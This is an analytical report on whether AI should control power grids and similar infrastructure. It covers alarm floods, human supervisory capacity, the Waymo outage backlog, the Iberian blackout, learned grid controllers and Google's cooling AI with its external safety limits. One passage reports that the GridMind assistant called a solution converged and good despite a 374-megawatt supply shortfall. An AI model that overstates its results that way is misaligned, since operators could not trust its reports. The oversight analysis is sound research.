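EPRI tested several simple remedies on alarm records from simulators and real plants. Software can wait briefly before it announces an alarm, in case the condition clears by itself. It can hide a "high" alarm once a "very high" alarm for the same tank has sounded. It can also recognise an event such as a shutdown and suppress the alarms that always follow it, or keep them visible and highlight the unusual ones. These methods significantly reduced the number of alarms. Operators preferred whichever scheme removed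 the most alarms, provided they could still look up the hidden information.

This is a strong objection to using alarm counts to argue for AI control. The methods are fixed automation, and they take over part of the diagnosis while the operator still chooses what to do. At Milford Haven, these methods would have had to remove about three-quarters of the alarms to bring each operator down to 30 in ten minutes, the rate at which professionals begin to fall behind, and more than 92% to meet the ISA limit.

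The reply's first weakness is that companies have been slow to act on it. In *Survey on excessive alarms*, Prince, Wollenberg and Bertagnolli (1989) had already found that power control centres needed better alarm processing and proposed that each event should produce only one alarm. The FirstEnergy records date from 2016 and 2017, more than 25 years later. EPRI found that utilities hesitated to spend the time and money that a plant-wide review seemed to require. New digital systems can make the problem worse because engineers can easily add alarms to them.

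The second weakness is that engineers have to know in advance which alarms belong together. They can know this for a reactor shutdown, which produces much the same alarms each time. A new combination of faults may match none of their rules, or may match the wrong rule, which then hides an alarm the operator needs. The alarm software can also fail, as it did before the North American blackout of 2003.

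A well-designed alarm system can reduce 50 alarms from one fault to a single alarm, but even a perfect system would leave the operator with every fault that needs a decision. How many faults an operator can handle depends on how long each one takes and how long the others can wait.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of semi-independent systems that one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can run by itself before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. The formula is:

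FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

If each system can run by itself for NT minutes and then needs IT minutes of the operator's attention, one operator can handle NT ÷ IT + 1 systems. While one system runs by itself, the operator has time to deal with NT ÷ IT others, and the 1 counts the system the operator has just left.

Suppose a system can run unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. One operator can supervise 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11 such systems. If trouble cuts the unattended time to 2 minutes, the limit falls to 2 ÷ 1 + 1 = 3, and an operator supervising 11 systems has eight too many. Trouble would probably also lengthen each intervention. If each took 2 minutes, the limit would be two systems.

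The formula also assumes that the systems need attention one after another. If all 11 need it at the same time, the operator reaches the first immediately and the last after 10 minutes. The average wait is 5 minutes, even though neglect time and interaction time have not changed.

Even on a quiet day, 11 systems are too many, because each takes up one-eleventh of the operator's time and together they leave none free. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became significantly worse when people were busy more than 70% of the time. That would limit the operator in this example to seven systems.

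Olsen and Goodrich knew that neglect time can vary for the same robot. It falls when the environment becomes more difficult, and when operators distrust the robot and intervene sooner than they need to. A designer can also increase it in useless ways, for instance by making the robot slower. As an operator takes on more robots, each intervention takes more effort, partly because the operator has to remember what each robot was doing.

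### Adding the time that systems wait

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

A system waits either because the operator is busy with another system or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. In the example, one minute of waiting reduces the limit from 11 systems to 10 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 6, and from three to two during the trouble.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, to supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew by themselves, but the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and the other with 13.

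Problems that nobody had noticed caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting their turn. In the busier session, unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of the total measured delay, which included the time participants spent making decisions.

Three participants used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Even with this version, the predicted number of drones one person could control was 36% lower than under the original formula. In the worst case, it was 67% lower.

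The people who struggled most had software that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they neglected the drones. With only three people per version, this could be chance, but it is a warning about AI assistants that give advice and leave every action to the operator, because reading and comparing recommendations is also work.

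Researchers disagree about whether the original fan-out formula is too generous. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, from mathematics and simulations, that the largest workable team is always at least as large as the formula predicts. It also found that the limit depends on how much neglect and interaction times vary, and on the order in which the person serves the robots. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested people and found that the two most common models both overestimate how many robots a person can handle. They trace the error to the operator's judgment of how long a robot can manage alone. The less accurate this judgment is, the fewer robots the operator can supervise. For a control room, the tests with people are the better guide, because an operator has to notice a problem before a schedule can help.

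### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested what happens when many systems request help at once. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the city. Its AI drives the cars and sends questions to remote staff when its confidence is low. Advocates of delegation propose a similar arrangement for infrastructure, in which the AI handles routine work and refers exceptions to people.

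A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

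Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that the first traffic signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests to the remote staff rose far above their usual number, and the staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. But the waiting cars had helped cause that traffic, so slow answers probably led to further stops. The fan-out formula has no term for this, because it treats neglect time as independent of how well the operator is coping.

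In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city officials counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The officials caution that they can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that their staff were too busy to record everything.

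Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how close its staff were to their limit. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, records that Waymo declined to tell a city hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If the whole fleet were on the road, agents could spend an average of at most 84 seconds per hour on each car. That would easily be enough if the cars rarely needed help, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies, including Waymo, disclosed how often their remote staff intervene.

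Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service sooner. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to cars that were blocking one another. These cars were no longer even semi-independent, so remote staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each request as a separate case.

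Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request help. Staff can now mark an area as being without power, and an executive told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One decision by a person replaces hundreds of separate approvals, so in the terms used earlier, the staff moved from being in the loop at some intersections to being in command of the whole area.

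This supports the argument for delegation in one respect, because human approval was the bottleneck and extra staff would have had little to do on an ordinary day. But the AI needed the most help in conditions that affected every car, so its good record on ordinary days was little help in predicting how many people it would need during a power cut. The remedy also depends on people recognising the emergency and marking the right area, and a mistake would affect every car in that area.

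Permission to cross dark intersections also covers only one kind of emergency. It doesn't help a car that can't get through a flooded street. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets during a storm in November 2026, causing traffic jams, and that the company paused its service again.

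## Events too fast for human response

Waymo's remote staff fell behind over several hours, but a disturbance on a power grid can be over before an operator has answered one alarm. People can be too slow to respond even when a problem has few variables. A short circuit on a line has an obvious remedy, but the line must be disconnected within a fraction of a second, so grid companies leave the job to a relay. Planning a year's maintenance involves far more variables, but people can do it because they have months.

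### How long a person needs

An operator has to notice a disturbance, work out its cause, choose a remedy and carry it out. SCADA readings arrive only every few seconds, so failures less than a second apart can appear on the screen together. Diagnosis may then depend on contingency analysis tools, which tend to run every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). An operator who switches several pieces of equipment between two runs is relying on results for a grid that has since changed.

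The professionals in the Louisiana alarm experiment needed at least 19 seconds per alarm on average, with no other work to do. A grid operator facing an unfamiliar disturbance would probably need minutes. The table compares this with other response times, including some from the Iberian blackout described below.

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| A relay disconnects faulty equipment | A fraction of a second |
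| Governors begin to change a generator's output | Milliseconds to seconds |
| A tap changer makes its first adjustment to a transformer's voltage | 10 to 60 seconds |
| An experienced operator answers one simulated alarm | 19 to 26 seconds |
| Contingency analysis produces new results | 5 to 15 minutes |
| A gas-fired power station starts up | 90 minutes or more |

Some automatic equipment is no faster than a person. Bialek (2026) explains that tap changers have built-in delays so that they don't react to every brief change in voltage.

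Fast events may also become more common. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission companies, says the growth of wind power, solar power and direct-current links is creating new kinds of instability, some of which develop faster than those of traditional grids.

### Reactive power and voltage

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a failure of voltage control, which depends on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, most power flows from generators to customers and does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. It does no useful work overall, but equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars.

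A high-voltage line supplies reactive power when lightly loaded and absorbs it when heavily loaded, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) gives the example of a sunny day, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and less power travels through the transmission network.

Operators can lower the voltage by connecting a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. A reactor of this kind is either on or off. Generators with suitable controls can adjust continuously, absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rises.

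In Spain, the rules required this of gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric stations but not of wind and solar plants, which ran at a fixed power factor. Their reactive power therefore stayed in proportion to their output. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 megavars. If it cuts its output to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 megavars, even when the voltage is already too high.

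### The Iberian blackout

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E concluded in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026) that this was the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting the voltage that morning, and one reactor in the south switched on or off six times in three hours. Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate between regions. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two episodes, one from 12:03 to 12:08 and the other from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators followed an agreed procedure, reconnecting lines and reducing exports. This stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

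The oscillations had at first lowered the voltage, so the operators had disconnected some reactors. At 12:22 they began reconnecting them, which helped keep the voltage stable for about ten minutes. Then the voltage rose quickly.

| Time | Seconds since the rise began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 megawatts of generation |
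| 12:33:16 | 76 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 77 to 78 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Generators in Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out of service |
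| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Each loss of generation made the next more likely. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's transmission company, Red Eléctrica, reports that the generation behind the transformer in Granada was absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power before it disconnected. Its disconnection ended that absorption and also reduced the flow of power north towards France, so the lines absorbed less reactive power too. Both effects raised the voltage, which helped to disconnect more generators.

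The failures also came closer together. About 19 seconds passed between the losses in Granada and Badajoz, and about one second between Badajoz and the next group. Within that group, the gaps ranged from 27 to 233 milliseconds.

### Why manual control failed

At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators switched the reactors by hand, and ENTSO-E found that they didn't have time to connect the rest.

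A person would have had trouble noticing the danger. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, reports that the transmission side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer disconnected, so an alarm set at the Spanish limit would not have sounded there. The voltage was probably too high on the other side of the transformer, in the local network that collected power from the generators.

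An operator who noticed the Granada loss immediately and responded in 19 seconds, as the Louisiana professionals did, would have finished as the Badajoz plants were disconnecting. Three seconds later, the grid was losing synchronization with the rest of Europe. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. In Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a post on a Spanish law blog.

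Manual switching had worked between 12:22 and 12:32, when the operators had minutes to act, but it failed once they had only seconds. This is strong evidence that people can't control fast voltage changes by hand, though it doesn't show that the missing reactors would have prevented the grid's collapse.

The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, estimated how much generation the grid could lose before the voltage became uncontrollable. At a substation near Seville, the margin was 1,268 megawatts, less than the roughly 2,000 megawatts lost in the three events. The margin would have been 2,964 megawatts if operators had reversed the line and reactor switching they did between 12:00 and 12:30, or 2,758 megawatts if five gas-fired stations had been running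 in Andalusia, as five were two days later.

Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that reactors can't replace the continuous control that power stations were supposed to provide, and blames stations that didn't absorb enough reactive power. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Endesa and Iberdrola, which own power stations, commissioned the work by Rouco and EPRI. The panel was more independent, though it included experts from the Spanish and Portuguese grid companies. It faulted both the power stations' performance and the manual operation of the reactors.

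Some of the decisions that left the grid vulnerable were made without time pressure. A power station in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Gouverneur reports that another unit replaced it overnight, but that Red Eléctrica decided in the morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. According to EPRI, fewer large stations that could control voltage were running than on any other day that year. A faster controller at 12:32 would still have had too few of these stations available.

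### What fixed automation could have done

The need for a fast response is a reason to automate, but it is a reason to use AI only if engineers can't specify the right response in advance. Engineers can specify it for most of what went wrong in Spain.

A local controller can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a set level. EPRI reports that France has automatic switching on about half of its reactors and capacitors. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. Engineers must choose the settings carefully, because too many devices switching together can push the voltage too far the other way. But the Swedish devices used fixed rules to handle a dangerous event in less time than an operator needs to deal with one alarm.

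Generators can also control voltage automatically. EPRI says almost all grids with a lot of renewable power stopped using fixed power factor 10 to 20 years ago. Red Eléctrica had proposed that Spain do the same and was waiting for regulators to approve it. UKERC concludes that conditions on the day were difficult but should have been manageable.

The panel recommended voltage control by generators and better protection settings. Published accounts differ on what it recommended for reactors. Power Magazine reports that it wanted grid companies to automate them, while Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that it called for analysing the problem and considering a common European approach. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as "already technologically deployable".

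Changes to equipment settings and operating rules would slow some events down, so a faster controller is not the only solution. Some of the automatic relays that disconnected generators acted at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without a delay that would have let a brief rise pass. Better settings would keep more generators connected. Red Eléctrica also wants power stations to spread scheduled changes in output over ten minutes, rather than the 100 to 120 seconds some now take, which would give operators and slower equipment, such as tap changers, more time to adjust.

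Automation also has to respond to the right problem. In Spain, the falling frequency triggered automatic load shedding at 49.5 hertz, beginning with about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at hydroelectric storage stations. The panel found that load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it could not stop the collapse.

The emergency plan's designers had prepared mainly for low frequency, not high voltage. The plan cut demand, which reduces the load on the lines and tends to raise the voltage, so it made the high voltage worse. The panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid even with more inertia. The panel now wants emergency plans to detect rapid voltage changes as well. The argument for AI is stronger before engineers have seen a given kind of blackout, because afterwards they can write rules for it.

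### What an AI controller could add

An AI controller might have recognised the danger earlier. The first large voltage swings came at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. EPRI regards such swings as a sign of ineffective voltage control and a precursor to instability, but Red Eléctrica says conditions at noon were normal and gave no indication of what followed.

An early warning could have changed the outcome because the slowest remedies were also among the most useful. After the oscillations, Red Eléctrica decided to start a gas-fired station in Andalusia, which needed 90 minutes to start. To have it running by 12:32, operators would have had to give the order by 11:02. A convincing warning at 10:30 would have left them about half an hour to decide. One station might not have been enough, since Rouco's estimate was based on five. But EPRI notes that many large hydroelectric units,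 which start faster, had shut down that morning, and that the public reports don't explain why operators didn't use them.

Rouco showed that a simple calculation of how fast the voltage was changing at a substation in western Spain can reveal the warning signs. It clearly showed instability on 22 April, 24 April and the morning of 28 April, and none on 5 May. But he applied it after the blackout, when he knew which days to examine. The swings on 22 and 24 April did not lead to a blackout, so an operator who treated every warning as a sign of imminent collapse would have been wrong twice in a week. A learned model might do better by also considering other conditions, such as how few power stations were controlling the voltage. To show this, researchers would have to test it on months of recordings and compare its missed events and false alarms with those of Rouco's measure.

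A better warning would also have helped only if someone acted on it. EPRI listened to recorded calls between control rooms in which Red Eléctrica's operators discussed the shortage of voltage control in the south. They said the market's preference for cheaper power stations was an obstacle to getting more. The operators already knew about part of the problem, and an AI that only gave advice would not have removed that obstacle.

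AI might also help with coordination. To reduce exports during the oscillations, Red Eléctrica accepted the cheapest offers to cut output. These came mostly from solar plants in the south, which absorbed less reactive power as they produced less. Reconnecting lines raised the voltage further. Each step made sense as a way to stop the oscillations, but together they left the grid less able to cope with high voltage. An operator would have had to weigh the oscillations, the exports, the location of the solar plants, the lines and the reactors together. The graph experiments suggest that people find this kind of problem hardest.

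The best argument for AI in the Iberian case is that the agreed procedure for stopping the oscillations was a set of fixed rules, and it had the harmful side effect of raising the voltage. An AI controller might have found a combination of actions that stopped the oscillations with a smaller rise in voltage, but so might ordinary optimisation software, if engineers had included the effect on voltage among its constraints. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, propose a security assessment that would check whether the next disconnection or switching operation could push the voltage past the relay settings before the controls respond. Such a check could warn operators about a dangerous step and leave the choice of remedy to them.

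The investigations of the blackout were not designed to test what an AI controller would have done. Direct evidence would have to come from trials of learned grid controllers, preferably in a simulation of that morning and in comparison with software that already includes the new rules. The trials would also have to withhold any information that operators lacked. At about 12:22, for example, Red Eléctrica saw demand on the transmission network rise unexpectedly by 845 megawatts. It later attributed nearly 700 megawatts of the rise to small generators, including rooftop panels, whose output it couldn't see. An AI controller with the same measurements would not have seen that output either.

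## AI control of power grids and other networks

Researchers have been training AI controllers to run power grids since at least 2019, but mostly in simulators. In control rooms, AI mainly advises human operators. The best-known AI controller of live equipment is outside the power industry. In 2018, Google let it run the cooling in several of its data centres.

### The grid as a decision problem

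Many AI controllers for grids use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers must first describe the grid as a set of states, actions, rewards and constraints. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) used a standard test grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators.

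The state is the information the controller has at each step. It can be as little as the load on every line or include voltages, demand, generator output and switch positions.

The controller can redispatch generators, which means changing how much power each one produces, or it can use switching, which means connecting or disconnecting a line or rearranging the connections inside a substation. Each substation in the simulator has two busbars, the conductors that join its lines, generators and customers. Moving some connections to the second busbar splits the substation in two and sends power along different routes. Switching is usually cheaper than redispatching because it doesn't require paying power stations to change their output.

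The controller tries to maximise the expected value of:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the controller earns 1 for each step the grid survives, and γ is 0.9. Action A reduces the load on the busiest line to 80% of its limit, but the grid collapses after three steps. Action B reduces it only to 90%, but the grid survives for ten steps. A earns 2.71 and B earns 6.51, so the controller should choose B, although it would choose A if it considered only the present loads.

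The constraints include line limits and a waiting time before the controller can operate the same equipment again. As on a real grid, an overload can start a cascade.

### Why a computer can't try every combination

The test grid allows 405 switching actions. About half duplicate others, because swapping everything between two identical busbars has no electrical effect. Removing the duplicates leaves 203, which a computer can easily simulate one by one.

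Sequences of actions are difficult to plan because there are so many of them. Five actions in a row can be chosen in 203⁵ ways, or about 345 billion. A computer that simulated a thousand sequences per second would need almost 11 years to try them all, but an operator needs an answer within minutes. Real transmission networks have thousands of nodes instead of 14. If each of 100 lines can be in or out of service, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, even without counting busbar configurations.

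Ordinary optimisation software can schedule a large power grid without checking every combination of plants, because it can rule out large groups of combinations at once. *Wanted* (Behr, 2021) describes how MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, decides which of 6,726 generating plants will run in each hour of the next day. The number of on-off combinations for a single hour has more than 2,000 digits, far too many to check individually, yet MISO's software produced a schedule in about two hours. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and its partners were developing a replacement to do this in 20 minutes or less by running several solution algorithms in parallel.

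Switching is harder for such software than scheduling, because each new arrangement changes how power divides among the lines. But a large number of possible arrangements doesn't by itself show that a grid needs a learned controller.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network contests

From 2019 to 2023, the French grid company RTE and its partners ran Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests based on the switching problem. Contestants wrote programs to keep a simulated grid from collapsing. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes the contests as an open benchmark for learning-based methods.

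The first contest used the 14-substation grid and allowed only switching. The organisers concluded in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) that real-time control of this kind was possible, especially with reinforcement learning, but that the programs were still far from the best achievable performance. They planned to use larger grids next.

Zetto and colleagues list the leading methods:

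| Year | Theme | Leading method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First contest | A neural network that began by imitating examples, then learned to estimate the value of each action |
| 2020 | Robustness | Reinforcement learning with one network to choose actions and another to judge them |
| 2020 | Robustness, second contest | Evolutionary search, which varies a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions |
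| 2021 | Trust | A mixture of modes built on the 2020 search method |
| 2022 | Adaptability | Tree search that simulates several steps ahead |
| 2023 | A remake of the 2022 contest | Tuned reinforcement learning with hand-written rules |

Most of these programs relied on some fixed automation. The 2019 winner introduced a warning threshold, so that the program acted only when a line came close to its limit, and all later entries used a similar rule. Early programs also simulated the few actions that the neural network ranked highest before choosing one. Some entries used expert rules, alone or with brute-force search, instead of reinforcement learning, and several of these finished in the top three.

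The Chinese technology company Baidu won the 2020 contest, which drew 300 contestants. The organisers called its program "superhuman" because it could handle five grid tasks at once, while they thought most people could manage two and the cleverest three. This label rests on a rule of thumb about multitasking rather than a comparison with operators who had faced the same scenarios. The organisers also reported that machine learning systems eventually failed in some emergencies that people could probably solve, and recommended pairing AI with human controllers.

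### The best recent results

Zetto and colleagues adapted AlphaZero, a method best known for mastering board games. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones. Their standard version acts when a line reaches 98% of its limit and runs up to 250 simulations before each action.

Each scenario had 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes per step. The table shows how much of the scenario each controller survived on average.

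| Controller | Share survived |
|---|---|
| No action | 10.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, redispatching generators | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, switching | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, switching, trained on easier tasks first | 51.2% |
| Tuned reinforcement learning with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero method with its original reward | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero method with a simple survival reward | 98.4% |

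The best controller does much better than doing nothing, which keeps the grid running for only about three days. But 98.4% is not good enough for a real grid. If the failures came halfway through a scenario on average, about 3% of scenarios ended in a collapse, or one every two and a half years. The 98.4% is also an average of the best performance in each of four training runs, so a typical version of the controller would do somewhat worse.

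Simpler designs did better. A reward that combined several goals reduced survival to about 56%, and controllers given only the line loads learned faster than those given all the data. A version that searched without learned guidance survived about 90% of the scenario, so much of the success seems to come from simulating ahead, which doesn't require a learned model. The comparison doesn't include skilled operators or good optimisation software, so it can't show how much an AI controller would add to a modern control room.

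### GridMind

Other researchers have built assistants around language models. These assistants don't learn to switch lines, but run conventional grid software at an engineer's request.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype of the same name from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An engineer who has loaded a test grid can, for example, ask GridMind to raise the demand at one node to 50 megawatts.

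1. The language model works out what the engineer wants.
2. It retrieves the current state of the grid model, including any earlier changes.
3. It selects a tool and prepares the inputs.
4. A conventional solver calculates the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits.
5. Software checks that the solver reached a solution, that supply and demand balance, and that no equipment exceeds its limits. If a check fails, GridMind can change the solver's settings, try another algorithm or ask the engineer for clarification.
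6. The language model explains the result, taking every number from the solver's stored output.

Jin and colleagues tested six language models on a 118-node grid, and all six completed the generator calculation every time. A solver did the arithmetic, so the smaller models performed as well as the larger ones.

The models agreed less when they had to judge which results mattered. When asked for the five most critical lines, five of the six models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165%. The task had no reference answer, so the agreement doesn't prove that the majority was right.

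Kibaek Kim, one of the developers of Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, says that all its numerical results come from trusted tools and that GridMind verifies them before users see them. But one sample output shows demand of 4,242 megawatts and generation of only about 3,868, a shortfall of 374 megawatts. GridMind flagged the gap and suggested possible causes, but still described the solution as converged and its quality as good. An engineer with time to investigate would probably notice the warning, but an operator in an emergency might read only the first few lines and miss it.

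### eGridGPT

In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, propose an assistant for control room operators. Their design includes a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that is updated with the latest measurements.

The operator asks eGridGPT a question, and its language model reads the question together with live data from SCADA, the state estimator and contingency analysis. The model drafts possible actions. Before the operator sees them, the digital twin simulates each one and passes on only the workable options. The operator can then add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and the simulations run again. A further check removes any action that could cause a major disruption, such as disconnecting a critical line. The operator sees the remaining options and makes the decision,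 and eGridGPT can't carry out any of them itself.

The evidence for eGridGPT covers much less than the design does. In the one preliminary case study, a language model matched the names of equipment in the real-time grid model to the names in the planning model. This took minutes, while staff usually need weeks. A simulation based on the matched names closely reproduced the power flow and frequency from the real-time model. Choi and colleagues didn't report an error rate, and the task involved no operating decisions.

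*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) presents a newer tool from the same laboratory that helps operators with alarms. In its example, many substations stop sending data, lines become overloaded and the frequency falls. The tool asks the operator whether to restart the communication link, recalculate the power flows and then redispatch generators, one question at a time. The operator answers yes or no to each.

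*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes the remaining hurdles, including extreme events that were absent from the AI's training, a shortage of training data caused by confidentiality agreements, and the question of whether AI needs an equivalent of the operators' certification. The laboratory runs its models on local computers because security rules for control rooms don't currently allow cloud services.

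### How accurate language models are on grid questions

Accuracy depends heavily on how narrow the task is. Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns questions about power cuts and other events into database queries. It answered all 64 test questions correctly, but the questions followed only two patterns, and the researchers had not yet thoroughly tested it on differently worded ones. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project from Argonne's similarly named one, describes an agent that assesses whether the grid can accommodate a new connection. The agent passed 49 of 56 test scenarios, or 87.5%.

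The Electric Power Research Institute has tested language models on broader engineering questions. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports that the results were poor, with GPT-5 doing best on difficult open-ended questions. Newer models have since replaced those tested. The institute updates its results in *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, where the leading models do well on many standard questions but less well on expert-level ones. Web search helps only slightly.

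These tests measure knowledge and analysis. An assistant could answer every question correctly and still recommend a bad action because a sensor was wrong, or give good advice too late.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google also began with an AI that gave advice. In 2016, the company and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended data centre cooling settings, which operators applied themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But the operators also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

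The 2018 system controls the equipment directly. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It rejects actions that would break a safety limit or whose results are too uncertain, then chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of limits before applying it.

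Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain the calculation in detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted Google's method to two other sites, a university campus and a commercial complex. The state consisted of 50 measurements, and each action consisted of 12 settings. The reward was the negative of the energy used in five minutes. At each step, the controller considered 100,000 possible actions.

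Several neural networks predicted the results of each action. Their average prediction is μ, and the standard deviation σ shows how much they disagreed. The controller kept an action only if:

μ(c) + α × σ(c) ≤ u

Here c is a quantity with a safety limit u, and α sets how cautious the controller is. From the remaining actions, the controller normally chose the one with the lowest μ(E) + α × σ(E), where E is energy use.

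Suppose α is 1 and the cooling water must stay at or below 7°C.

| Action | Water temperature, μ + σ | Energy use, μ + σ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 + 0.8 = 7.3°C | 90 + 5 = 95 | Rejected, because the water might be too warm |
| B | 6.4 + 0.3 = 6.7°C | 100 + 5 = 105 | Chosen |
| C | 6.2 + 0.4 = 6.6°C | 95 + 15 = 110 | Allowed, but too uncertain |

The controller chooses B even though the networks predict that C would use less energy. This caution works only if σ reflects how uncertain the predictions are. If the networks all make the same mistake, σ is small and a dangerous action can pass the test.

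Google therefore has the local control system, rather than the AI, enforce the limits that operators set. If the AI breaks a limit, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules.

### How much energy the cooling controllers save

Gamble and Gao reported that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began and about 30% below it nine months later. They attributed the improvement to having more training data. But a historical baseline is a weak comparison because equipment, weather and workloads also change.

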